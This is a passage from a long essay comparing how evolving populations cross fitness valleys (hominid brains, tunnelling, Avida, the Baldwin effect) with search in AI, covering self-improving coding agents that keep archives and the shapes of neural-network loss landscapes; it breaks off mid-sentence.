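*Homo naledi*, a species known from caves in South Africa, still had a small brain a few hundred thousand years ago, long after *Homo erectus* had evolved a larger one. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* finds that all of its known brains were smaller than 700 millilitres, the upper estimate of the grey ceiling, so it could have managed without shared childcare. Its survival is hard to reconcile with the idea that a larger brain was always an advantage, and fits better with a fitness landscape on which small-brained and large-brained hominids could both survive.

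The brains of living humans also look continuous with those of other primates. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* gives the human total as 86 billion neurons, the highest of any primate. Herculano-Houzel found that this is about what a primate brain of our size should contain, which suggests that evolution did not have to replace the basic design. A lineage could get from an ape's brain to ours by adding neurons, without passing through a stage in which a half-finished new design worked badly.

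Isler and van Schaik reach a similar conclusion from how primates live. Life span, the stability of the diet, the size of newborns, help with childcare and group size together account for 82.5 percent of the variation in relative brain size among nonhuman primates. When they add humans, the figure rises to 86 percent. Our relative brain size is extreme, but so is our combination of traits, which other large-brained primates have in milder form.

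All of this is good evidence that no separate biological design divides apes from humans, but weaker evidence about whether the intermediate stages were less fit. A brain that scales up can still pass through sizes whose disadvantages outweigh their benefits, and the start-up problem of culture could arise even if brain size increased smoothly.

### Long childhoods and failed rivals

In *AI self-improvement is possible*, bhauth interprets the same history differently. Humans take longer to reach adulthood than any other animal, and bhauth considers this a large evolutionary disadvantage. Horses are bigger and reach full size sooner, so body growth cannot explain the delay. bhauth concludes that the brain must need the time, because children build abstract skills on simpler ones.

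bhauth then asks why the other clever animals did not follow. Dolphins and elephants are fairly intelligent, but human-level intelligence did not develop gradually and at similar rates in several lineages. From this, bhauth infers that it could not easily evolve in steps "with a smooth cost-benefit curve", and that simply enlarging a brain would not have been enough.

The argument from childhood has several weak points. The limits of birth explain only a small part of slow human development, though a commenter on the post attributes the delay to them because a baby with a more mature brain could not pass through its mother's pelvis. Human newborns have about 30 percent of their adult brain mass and chimpanzees about 40 percent, but Burkart and colleagues cite a model in which a human pregnancy "should" last 11 months instead of 9, and two extra months cannot explain a childhood of well over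 a decade.

Other explanations of the long human childhood do better. The study of *Homo naledi* describes a trade-off in which a child's fast-growing brain uses energy that the body would otherwise use to grow. Isler and van Schaik add that animals with longer lives generally mature later, so if a larger brain helps an animal survive, a longer childhood may follow without being necessary for learning. On either account, the long childhood is a disadvantage that comes with a large brain. The benefits of a large brain evidently outweighed this disadvantage in humans, and the disadvantage alone does not show that their ancestors passed through a stage when it outweighed the benefits.

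The disadvantage may also be smaller than bhauth assumes. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* notes that humans have shorter intervals between births and lower adult death rates than chimpanzees, so human populations can grow faster even though their children mature slowly. It also finds milder forms of the human way of life in capuchin monkeys, toothed whales, elephants, crows and parrots, which looks more like a gradual series than a gap.

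The failure of other lineages to evolve human-level intelligence is harder to interpret. Suppose elephants have a fitness of 10 now, would have 9 with somewhat better minds, and would have 13 with human-level minds. A fitness valley then keeps them at their current intelligence. Now suppose human-level minds would give them a fitness of only 8, because the drawbacks of such a brain would always outweigh its benefits. They would remain at their current intelligence even without a valley. We can't observe which case is true, because the two differ only in the fitness of elephants with human-level intelligence, which don't exist.

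The figures can also differ between species. If Shulman is right that intelligence raises fitness only in species with hands and the right way of life, our ancestors' fitness could have risen from 10 to 11 to 13, while the elephants' would have fallen from 10 to 9 to 8. Intelligence would then be just as rare as if every species faced a valley. It might also be rare only because one lineage had to reach it first, and we are looking soon after that happened.

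To tell these explanations apart, biologists would need to vary one factor at a time. If the obstacle is a missing niche, larger brains should evolve when an animal's circumstances improve, without any period of lower fitness. The spread of large brains among birds that feed their young together is some evidence of this kind. If the obstacle is a valley, better circumstances should often make no difference until something carries the population across.

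### Looking back from the one place where it worked

Even the fact that humans evolved is weaker evidence than it seems. Observers exist only where intelligence evolved, so they will always find that it evolved in their own ancestors, however unlikely that was.

Suppose 50 lineages on a planet each have a 2 percent chance of reaching human-level intelligence. The chance that exactly one succeeds is 37 percent. Only planets where at least one succeeds have observers, and 58 percent of those have exactly one successful lineage. If each lineage's chance is instead one in a million, almost no planet has observers, but practically every planet that does has exactly one successful lineage. Being the only species on Earth with human-level intelligence therefore fits the second case even better than the first. It does not help us decide whether the low chance comes from fitness valleys, the disadvantages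 of intelligence or a lack of suitable niches.

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used this kind of reasoning to build what is now known as the "hard steps" model. Life must pass through n steps in order before a planet becomes uninhabitable, and each has an average waiting time far longer than the habitable period, T. Proposed steps include the origin of life, complex cells and human-level intelligence. If the average waiting times are τ₁ to τₙ, then

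chance of completing every step ≈ Tⁿ / (n! · τ₁ · τ₂ · … · τₙ)

average time left after the last step, where all succeed ≈ T / (n + 1)

The second formula does not include the waiting times. A step that usually takes 100 billion years and one that usually takes 10,000 billion look the same on planets where both happened, because both had to fit into the same short period.

Carter first took T, the time available for evolution, to be the Sun's lifetime of about 10 billion years. Humans appeared near the middle of that period, which suggested one hard step or perhaps two. Later estimates gave the Earth only about another billion years of habitability, which reduced T to about 5.5 billion years. The average time left after humans appeared would then be 0.9 billion years with five hard steps, close to the estimated one billion, compared with 2.75 billion with one.

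A valley could make a step hard, since a population may wait a very long time for the right combination of mutations. A step could also be hard because it needs a single very rare mutation or an environment that seldom occurs. The speed of hominid brain growth does not settle whether human intelligence was a hard step, because the model is about how long the step took to happen anywhere. Animals had existed for more than 500 million years before it happened in one lineage, and a few million years of rapid brain growth is compatible with a long wait beforehand.

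In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Mills and colleagues reject the premise. They argue that humans appeared late because conditions on Earth could not support them earlier. Large, active animals need plenty of oxygen, for example, and the atmosphere had too little for most of the planet's history. Each major step may have been fairly likely once the oceans, atmosphere and climate allowed it. Humans would then have evolved at roughly the time we should expect, and the long wait would not be evidence of improbable steps.

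They also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. Other lineages may have made the same innovation and died out without leaving a trace. The first lineage to succeed may also have changed the environment or occupied the niche, so no other could follow. A second technological species would have trouble getting started today because humans already use most of the suitable land.

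The reassessment removes a reason to believe that some steps were extremely unlikely, but it doesn't show that they were likely. Its account of timing is strongest for the steps that depended on oxygen and other global conditions. Those conditions had been in place for hundreds of millions of years before hominid brains began to grow, so they provide little evidence about whether there was a fitness valley between apes and humans.

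Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that evidence from outside our own ancestry is less exposed to the problem of selection. Observers will always find that their own ancestors became intelligent, but they could exist in a world without clever crows. Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2023), in *Why birds are smart*, report that crows and parrots match great apes such as chimpanzees in cognitive ability, though their brains weigh 1 to 25 grams and those of great apes weigh about 400. According to *Bird brains*, songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size.

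Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago, and AI Impacts describes the bird's cerebral architecture as strikingly different from any mammal's. Güntürkün and colleagues list four features that may be necessary for complex thought, including large numbers of neurons in the areas that combine information, and find that birds and mammals evolved all four independently. Two such different lines reached roughly the abilities of an ape, which makes a deep valley below that level unlikely, although their common ancestor may have had some rare advantage that both inherited. Only our own lineage is known to have gone from an ape's abilities to a human's.

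## How populations cross valleys, in biology and in AI search

A species can cross a fitness valley because it consists of many individuals, and the less fit ones often survive for a while by luck. Population geneticists have worked out how often that luck brings a population to a better genotype on the far side, and how long that takes. AI researchers have since written programs that deliberately keep weak candidates, hoping for similar results.

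### Drift in small groups

Chance can outweigh selection in a small population. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, use this formula for the probability that a harmful mutation spreads to all N members of a population:

chance of spreading = (e^δ − 1) / (e^(Nδ) − 1)

Here δ is the fraction by which the mutation lowers fitness. If δ is 1 percent, the chance is one in 171 in a group of 100, compared with one in 100 for a mutation with no effect on fitness. The chance drops to about one in 2.2 million in a group of 1,000 and is practically zero in a group of a million.

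Wright built his shifting balance theory on this effect. He imagined a species that lives in many small, partly isolated groups. Random changes in the frequency of gene variants (genetic drift) carry one group down into a valley, and selection then takes it up a higher peak on the other side. Migrants from that group then spread the better genotype to the others.

Living in small groups can greatly speed up a crossing. Suppose a second mutation turns the 1 percent disadvantage into a 10 percent advantage, and each mutation occurs once in a million births. If a million individuals live in 10,000 isolated groups of 100, the formulas of Weissman and colleagues imply that one of the groups will cross the valley in roughly 5,000 generations, compared with about 100,000 for a single population of a million. Groups of 1,000 would do no better than the single population, because drift stops being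 the main way across at a group size of about 700. In *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, Bitbol and Schwab (2014) find more generally that splitting a population speeds up the crossing considerably only if each group is small enough to cross by drift, and that at best the whole population crosses as fast as its fastest group.

Wright's critics mainly doubt the last stage. The groups must exchange few enough migrants for drift to work, but enough for the better genotype to spread. In a sexual species, migrants with both mutations mate with locals who have neither, and many of their children inherit only one. In 1997 the geneticists Jerry Coyne, Nicholas Barton and Michael Turelli reviewed the theory and concluded that few if any natural adaptations required it, since ordinary selection in large populations could explain them. The small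 bands of early humans were not isolated in the sense the calculation needs if they regularly exchanged mates.

### Stochastic tunnelling

In a larger population, most individuals can stay on the old peak while a rare lineage crosses the valley. This process is called stochastic tunnelling, and Weissman and colleagues derive its rate for asexual organisms. In their model, the original genotype, A, has fitness 1. One mutation turns A into B, with fitness 1 − δ, and a second turns B into C, with fitness 1 + s. The mutations occur with probabilities μ₀ and μ₁ per individual per generation.

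Each generation produces about Nμ₀ new B individuals. Because B is less fit, each B lineage shrinks on average by a fraction δ per generation. Added up over all generations, the average lineage has

1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … = 1/δ

members before it dies out. Each member has a chance μ₁ of producing a C, and each new C has a chance of about s of escaping early extinction. (Yudkowsky's formula has 2s, because it assumes a different amount of luck in reproduction.) A new B individual therefore has a chance of μ₁s/δ of founding the lineage that takes over. Multiplying this by the number of new B individuals gives the rate of crossing, and the average wait is the inverse of that rate:

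average wait ≈ δ / (N · μ₀ · μ₁ · s)

With a million individuals, mutation rates of one in a million, a 1 percent disadvantage and a 10 percent final gain, the wait is 100,000 generations, because one B individual appears per generation and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The calculation is 0.01 / (10⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 0.1).

These chances are spread very unevenly across B lineages. Most lineages disappear within a few generations, but about one in 100 lasts for around 100 generations and grows to around 100 members, which gives it about 10,000 opportunities for the second mutation. Nearly all the successes come from these lineages. The population as a whole never enters the valley. At any time, about 100 of its million members are B, so its average fitness is lower by only one part in a million. If B lineages didn't survive at all, both mutations would have to occur in the same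 birth, and the wait would be 10 million generations.

The formula holds only if the disadvantage is large enough to matter before the second mutation arrives. In this example, the disadvantage stops mattering somewhere below 0.06 percent. The valley then behaves like a plateau, and the population crosses it in a few thousand generations.

A second harmful intermediate makes the wait far longer. The B lineage must produce a second harmful mutant, whose lineage must survive until it produces the final genotype. This multiplies the chance of success by another factor of μ/δ, which is one in 10,000 here.

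| Harmful intermediates on the route | Average wait in generations | At one generation an hour | At 25 years a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 hours | 250 years |
| One | 100,000 | 11 years | 2.5 million years |
| Two | 1 billion | 114,000 years | 25 billion years |

The number of bad steps matters much more than how bad each one is. Raising the disadvantage of a single intermediate from 1 to 10 percent makes the wait only ten times longer. If the two intermediates in the bottom row were neutral instead of harmful, the wait would fall from a billion generations to less than 100,000. Weissman and colleagues checked their theory against simulations, with 500 runs for each setting. The two agreed closely except near some boundaries between regimes.

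For a hominid population of 10,000, the formula gives a wait of 10 million generations, or 250 million years, in the single-valley example. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate us from chimpanzees. But that wait is for one specific pair of mutations in a specific order. If either mutation can come first and both intermediates are equally harmful, the wait halves. If any of 1,000 different pairs would work, the wait falls from 10 million generations to 10,000. Nobody knows how many such pairs existed for hominid brains. We therefore cannot conclude that a valley one mutation wide trapped our ancestors, though one several mutations wide would be a serious obstacle unless there were a very large number of routes across it.

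How a population crosses a valley also affects where it can end up. *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) explains that when a population crosses by tunnelling, the step out of the valley must more than make up for the earlier loss, because the new genotype has to compete with the original one. After drift, the whole population is already in the valley, so any improvement can spread. In a population at fitness 8, a mutation that raises fitness to 9 can spread even if the population's ancestors had a fitness of 10. Drift can therefore leave a population on a lower peak than the one it came from.

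### Recombination

Sexual reproduction can combine harmful mutations from two parents, as when a B parent and a D parent had a C child in the earlier example. But the C child will almost certainly mate with an A, because nearly everyone in the population is an A. If the two genes are on different chromosomes, half of the C's children will inherit only one of the two mutations. A 10 percent advantage cannot make up for losing the combination in half of the offspring.

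If the genes lie close together on one chromosome, recombination may separate them in only 1 percent of births. The combination then breaks up more slowly than it spreads. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, find that breakup starts to outpace spread when the recombination rate between the genes is about equal to the final advantage, s. At the best rate, which is low, recombination can shorten the wait for a crossing by up to several orders of magnitude. At high rates, in a large population with clearly harmful intermediates, the wait grows exponentially with population size, so the crossing effectively never happens.

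Sex is therefore not a general way to cross valleys. It helps most when the genes involved are neighbours, but a trait like intelligence depends on genes spread over many chromosomes. Recombination is more useful when each change is already beneficial on its own, because it can then combine improvements that arose in different lineages.

### Changing conditions and new uses

A valley can also disappear for a time. Suppose a cold period raises the fitness of design B from 8 to 11, while A stays at 10 and C at 15. B now has a 10 percent advantage over A, and once it has escaped early extinction, it needs about 280 generations to take over a population of a million. When the climate warms again, B falls back to 8, but almost every individual is now a B, and C is one mutation away. Any surviving A individuals will start to spread again and could take over within about 110 generations. In the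 population of a million, a C mutant appears about once a generation, so C will probably win. In a population of 10,000, one appears about every 100 generations, so either A or C could easily win.

Some microbes can get a similar benefit without any change in their environment, by switching between physical states that their genes allow. *Phenotypic Switching Can Speed up Microbial Evolution* models cells with a second state in which the first mutation does no harm. A population can cross the valley in that state even if the state is less fit than the original. At the best switching rates, switching shortens the wait for a crossing by many orders of magnitude.

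Feathers are the usual example of a change of function. Several dinosaurs that could not fly had feathers or feather-like filaments, which probably kept them warm or served for display. If the feathers on the half-wing in the earlier example also added 3 to fitness by keeping the animal warm, its fitness would rise from 8 to 11, above the original 10. There would be no fitness valley, although an engineer who scored the same animals only on flight would see no progress for a long time.

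Shulman's claim that intelligence was already useful in social life also relies on a change of function. For a trait that needed a great many mutations, this explanation is more promising than tunnelling because selection can favour each mutation in turn.

### Programs that evolve

Biologists can rarely see every ancestor of a complex trait, but Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) could in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* because their organisms were computer programs. In their software, Avida, short programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Each population contained 3,600 programs. The ancestor had 50 instructions and could only copy itself.

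A program ran faster if it performed any of nine logic functions. The simplest ones doubled its speed. The hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks the positions where they agree, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it took 19 instructions. They varied which of the functions earned a reward:

| Rewarded functions | Populations that evolved EQU |
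|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the bottom row failed to evolve EQU even though they tried more genotypes, about 21.5 million each on average, compared with 12.2 million where all nine functions earned a reward. Without rewards for simpler functions, selection did not favor the parts from which a program could build EQU. No particular part was essential, since EQU still evolved at least once in each of the 36 environments that lacked one or two of the rewards.

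In one population, Lenski and colleagues followed the winning lineage through the 111 steps that led to EQU. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps were small, but two cut fitness by more than half. One of these two destroyed a simpler function, NAND. Only two programs ever had the resulting genotype, and the next mutation in the lineage produced EQU, which makes this a clear case of tunnelling. To test whether the harmful mutation had been necessary, the researchers undid it in the successful program, and EQU disappeared.

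In five of the 23 successful populations, the step just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it. Earlier harmful steps may also have been necessary, but this test covered only the step just before EQU. At least three populations therefore crossed a valley to reach EQU. Populations evolved EQU often when simpler functions were rewarded, and never when they weren't.

Lenski and colleagues expected the objection that they had biased the experiment by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates, so an experiment that rewards them is the right test. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks selection cannot build complex features at all. But it leaves open whether the intermediate stages of human intelligence were useful, because the researchers decided in advance what Avida would reward.

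Avida also makes valleys easier to cross than most natural settings do. A given change to an instruction occurs about once in 10,000 copies, 100 times the rate in the tunnelling example above. Because the wait to cross a valley depends on the product of two mutation rates, this difference alone makes the wait 10,000 times shorter.

Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution*, tested the value of harmful mutations more directly. They prevented such mutations in some populations of digital organisms and allowed them in others. The unrestricted populations reached higher fitness, even though they lost offspring to harmful mutations, because some of those mutations became stepping stones across otherwise impassable valleys.

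The protected populations resemble the hill climber that accepts improvements and ties but no losses. In Avida, at least, this rule leads to worse results in the long run. Covert adds in a blog post that harmful mutations that later prove useful are extremely rare, that evolution can stall for very long periods without them, and that nobody can predict which ones will help.

### Learning as a guide to evolution

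Learning can make a fitness landscape easier for evolution to search, even though offspring do not genetically inherit what their parents learned. This is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Hinton and Nowlan demonstrated it with a deliberately extreme simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

Each simulated organism had a small neural network with 20 possible connections, each controlled by one gene. A gene could fix its connection as present or absent, or leave it as a switch for the organism to set by learning. One of the 2^20 possible networks (about a million) was useful, and all the others were equally useless. The organism learned by trying random switch settings, and it stopped if it found the useful network.

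Without learning, the landscape is flat except for a single spike. An organism with 19 correct connections is no fitter than one with none, so selection does not favor it for being close. With learning, an organism whose fixed genes are all correct has some chance of finding the remaining settings during its life, and the fewer that remain, the higher the chance. The table assumes 1,000 tries in a lifetime.

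| Connections left to learning, with all the others correct | Possible settings | Chance of finding the good network |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
| 5 | 32 | Almost 100% |

Each additional correct gene now makes success during a lifetime more likely, so selection can favour it, and the spike in fitness becomes a hill with gentle slopes. In the simulation, populations that learned found the good network after producing far fewer organisms than the million or so that a blind search would need, while populations that did not learn never found it. Mating partly explains the difference. A rare organism with all 20 genes correct would usually fail to pass on the full combination when it mated with an ordinary one, whereas a learner's children could learn the correct settings they had not inherited.

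The last few genes often stayed open, since an organism that can find five settings in a few dozen tries gains little from having them fixed. According to *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), a commentary on the simulation, the main point is that a partial set of genes gains value when it would otherwise be useless.

Hinton and Nowlan's organisms faced a plateau rather than a valley, because all the wrong networks were equally bad. Learning can help a population cross a valley too if organisms can make up for a bad gene during their lives, but the simulation does not test this. It also assumes that an organism recognizes the good network when it finds it. Hinton and Nowlan said the effect may be important for biology if natural landscapes lack convenient slopes, but is of little interest if they already have them. They knew of no easy way to find out which is true.

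The outer search for neural network designs benefits in the same way. Researchers only have to specify a network that training can make work, so they can see the value of a design that is only approximately right.

### AI programs that keep an archive

Some AI researchers have automated part of the outer search by using a language model to rewrite the software around itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to coding agents, which let a language model read and edit files and run commands to fix software. The system is named after Darwin and the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

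The program begins with one simple agent and keeps an archive of the agents that descend from it. Each round, it picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it has, but never reaches zero. The parent studies records of its attempts at the test tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The new agent is tested on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. The best agents go on to a test of 200 tasks. Every agent that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The language model's weights never change.

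After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of its test tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects, while the original agent solved 20.0 percent. On Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. These changes also improved results with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the score rose from 19.0 to 59.5 percent.

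Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that accepted only improvements would have discarded both. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence for keeping weaker agents as stepping stones, much as novelty search keeps behaviours whether or not they are closer to the goal.

The dips are weaker evidence than those in Avida. An agent that solves 40 percent of such tasks in the long run will often score between 34 and 46 percent on a test of 60 tasks, so a small drop may be bad luck. Even a real drop may not have been necessary. Lenski and colleagues showed that a harmful mutation was essential by undoing it, whereas a falling score in the family tree shows only that the search took that path.

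Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without an archive, which made very little progress. This version always built on its latest agent, however bad, as long as that agent could still edit code, so one poor change could spoil everything that followed. A greedy search would have avoided that problem by always going back to the best agent so far. The comparison therefore shows the danger of keeping every change, but it doesn't test whether keeping only improvements also holds back progress.

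Greedy search has produced similar gains. Zhang and colleagues describe SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, as a form of hill climbing. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), its score rose from 17 to 53 percent on a random selection of SWE-bench tasks. The tasks and conditions differ, so we can't use the two results to rank the methods. But SICA's result shows that a coding agent can improve a great deal when each new best agent builds on the previous best.

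### Judging an agent by its descendants

Both SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine prefer parents with high scores. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) question this preference in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, where they report a mismatch between agents' benchmark scores and how much their descendants go on to improve.

In an invented example, agent X solves 40 percent of the tasks, and its three descendants solve 35, 38 and 35 percent. Agent Y solves 30 percent, but its descendants solve 45, 50 and 43 percent. A greedy program that compared X and Y before they had descendants would have produced descendants only from X. Y's descendants may do better because Y's features are easier to build on or its code is easier to edit.

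The Huxley-Gödel Machine, named after the biologist Julian Huxley, therefore judges an agent by the results of its whole family. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the program keeps a range of plausible success rates for each family and narrows it as test results come in. It draws a random value from each range and expands the family with the highest draw. A family with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and another chance. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing this family measure perfectly would be enough to imitate Schmidhuber's original machine.

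| System | How it chooses what to modify | Reported result on SWE-bench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | The best agent so far | From 17% to 53% on a random selection |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Any agent, with a preference for high scores and few children | From 20.0% to 50.0% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | By the record of an agent's whole family | 56.7% on a set of 60 |

The percentages in the table come from different language models and selections of tasks, so Wang and colleagues' own comparison is more informative. In it, the *Huxley-Gödel Machine* did better than earlier methods on both SWE-bench and Polyglot, with less processor time. This is good evidence that an agent's own score leaves out something important about its future, though a comparison of whole systems cannot show how much of the gain came from the family measure alone. It is not direct evidence of valleys, because a score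 can predict descendants' performance poorly even when every agent in the best lineage scores higher than its parent.

Later systems changed other parts of the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed, handwritten procedure for proposing changes, so it can keep improving only if better coding also means better self-modification. *Hyperagents* (2026) removes this restriction by letting agents rewrite the procedure too. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewing agent evolves along with the coding agent and gives feedback before the full test. Like Lenski and colleagues' rewards for simpler functions, this feedback adds information between complete failure and complete success.

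Scores have continued to rise. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* cites work by Liu and colleagues that reached 78.3 percent on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3 percent on Polyglot. But that work used a much newer language model, Qwen3.6, and a better model can raise the score of any agent built around it. We therefore can't tell much from the size of these gains about whether keeping weak agents caused them.

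### What carries over to human researchers

Several of these mechanisms have counterparts in how human researchers choose methods. Separate research groups are a little like Wright's isolated populations. A group can spend years on a method that performs worse than the standard one, and if the method eventually succeeds, publication spreads it to other groups. If all groups quickly adopt whatever leads the current benchmark, the field behaves more like one large population, and fewer people work on the alternatives.

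A small minority can preserve an alternative. In the tunnelling example, 100 individuals in a million were enough for an eventual crossing, and the rest of the population lost nothing. Storing a weak program takes even fewer resources, and most of the resources go into developing and testing it. A single SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks, so giving more rounds to weak agents means giving fewer to strong ones.

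An archive is also much better at crossing short valleys than long ones, because each extra step multiplies the odds against crossing, though less severely than in biology. A weak agent with a 1 percent chance of being selected in each round has a 55 percent chance of producing at least one child in 80 rounds. If its child and grandchild are equally weak, the line has only about a 5 percent chance of reaching a great-grandchild in those 80 rounds, and every change along the way must also be the right one.

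Researchers who understand a design well enough can skip the intermediate stages. They can also copy a good combination exactly, whereas a sexual population can lose it through recombination. When they cannot predict which weak method will become useful, they are in much the same position as Covert, who could not tell in advance which harmful mutations would lead to later gains.

The experiments suggest three practical rules for that situation. A new design needs proper tuning before researchers compare it with the established one, for the reason Hinton and Nowlan gave. If the design works only when four settings are right, and each has ten possible values, a single test with default settings can show no sign that it works. Tests that give credit for parts of a task are more useful than tests that reward only the finished result. When a method has led to several others, their progress may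 be a better guide to its promise than its own first score.

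## Whether gradient descent meets valleys or plateaus

A few members of a population can cross a fitness valley while most stay out of it. An ordinary training run has only one set of weights, and each step moves them down the local slope, so whether it gets stuck depends heavily on the shape of the loss landscape. Nobody can draw a landscape with billions of dimensions, so researchers prove theorems about simplified networks, study random functions that may resemble real loss functions, and measure the loss along paths between trained networks.

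### A valley in a network with one weight

Some loss landscapes contain valleys, even with a single weight. One example is a network that multiplies its input x by a weight w and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. This is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common type of artificial neuron. In its two training examples, the correct output is 2 for the input 1 and 1 for the input −1. The loss is the sum of the squared errors.

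With a positive weight, the neuron responds only to the input 1. The loss is then (2 − w)² + 1, which reaches its minimum of 1 at w = 2. With a negative weight, the neuron responds only to the input −1, and the loss is 4 + (1 + w)², which reaches its minimum of 4 at w = −1. At w = 0 the loss is 5. Gradient descent from a small negative weight therefore ends at w = −1. Reaching the better solution from there would require the loss to rise from 4 to 5 first.

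A second neuron of the same kind can remove the problem. Suppose the network adds the outputs of two neurons, one with a small positive weight and one with a small negative weight. The first weight moves to 2 and the second to −1, and the loss falls smoothly to 0. The network gets stuck only if all its weights start with the same sign. With random signs, that happens half the time with two neurons, but with 20 neurons it happens in only about one in 524,000 starts. The hill is still there, but the extra weights provide a way around it, as design D did for the hill climber in the earlier example.

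Larger networks can have bad local optima too. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2018), Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir gave a computer-assisted proof that such optima exist in networks of 6 to 20 ReLU neurons, even when a network of the same size could fit the data perfectly. Their training runs often ended in these optima, but much less often when the network was slightly larger than the task required.

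### Saddle points

A point where the slope is zero in every direction is a minimum only if the loss rises in all of them. If it rises in some directions and falls in others, the point is a saddle, like the top of a mountain pass. As a rough illustration, suppose each direction is equally likely to lead up or down, independently of the others. Then half of these flat points are minima with one weight, one in 1,024 with 10 weights, and about one in 10^30 with 100 weights.

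*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) uses a better version of this argument, from physicists' work on random smooth functions. In these functions, flat points with a high loss nearly always have many directions that lead down. Points where every direction leads up occur almost entirely near the lowest possible loss, so a search that keeps descending should end close to the best value.

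Dauphin and colleagues checked whether the pattern holds for real networks, which are not random functions. They trained a small network with one hidden layer on reduced versions of two standard image collections, and located flat points with Newton's method, which uses curvature as well as slope. Flat points with higher error had a larger share of directions that led down, as the theory predicts, though the curvatures did not match the random model exactly. These results are encouraging for small networks, but they cannot exclude a rare bad minimum, and Safran and Shamir proved that such minima exist.

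Saddles can still waste a great deal of time. Dauphin and colleagues illustrate one with the function

U = 5x² − y²

which has a saddle at x = 0, y = 0. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 1.02. If the search starts at x = 1 and y = 0.001, the loss drops from 5 to about 0.001 in the first 40 steps. Over the next 190 steps it drops by only another 0.01, because y is still tiny. Only then does the descent speed up, and y reaches 1 after about 350 steps. Someone who stopped the run at step 100 would probably conclude that it had reached a minimum.

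Newton's method would make things worse here, since it heads towards the saddle. Dauphin and colleagues propose a variant that divides the step in each direction by the absolute value of the curvature there. With a learning rate of 0.1, x shrinks as fast as before, but y grows by 10 percent per step and reaches 1 after about 73 steps. The variant beat standard methods on some deep and recurrent networks. It would not help in a true valley, where no direction leads down.

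### Level ridges in biology

Biological landscapes have many dimensions as well, and mutations that don't affect fitness can connect distant parts of them. An RNA molecule of 100 letters has 300 neighbours that differ by one letter. If 30 percent of them fold into the same shape, and selection is for that shape, then 90 of the possible mutations are neutral. Each of these leads to further neutral mutations, and biologists call the resulting web of equally fit genotypes a neutral network. A population can drift along this network until it is one mutation away from a fitter genotype.

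Sam Greenbury and colleagues tested the idea in *The structure of genotype-phenotype maps makes fitness landscapes navigable* (2022), using models of RNA folding, protein folding and protein assembly. They assigned fitness values to the resulting shapes at random, yet a path without valleys led from almost every shape to the fittest one. Without neutral mutations, random fitness values would produce a landscape full of traps.

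Experiments on a real enzyme gave a similar result. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Andrei Papkou and colleagues edited a gene that bacteria need to survive an antibiotic and measured the fitness of more than 260,000 variants. The landscape had 514 peaks, but many paths of steadily rising fitness led to the highest ones, so counting peaks is a poor way to judge whether evolution will get stuck. But the experiment covered only a small part of one gene, while intelligence depends on very many genes whose combined effects nobody has mapped.

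Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, compares these connected genotypes to the many settings of a large network that fit the training data equally well. He argues that what matters then is which of these solutions the search finds, since some will cope better with new conditions. He predicts that organisms with more complex gene regulation should generalize better, but offers no new data. His argument would also apply to the two skull networks that draw the same picture in different ways.

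### Low-loss paths between trained networks

Two training runs that start from different random weights normally end with very different weights but about the same loss. In 2018, two groups, led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler, found curves between such solutions along which the loss stayed low. Researchers call this mode connectivity, "mode" meaning a trained solution. They used to assume that higher loss separated such solutions.

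*The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) describes one way to search for such a curve. The two trained networks, θ₁ and θ₂, stay fixed, and a third set of weights, ψ, determines how the path between them bends:

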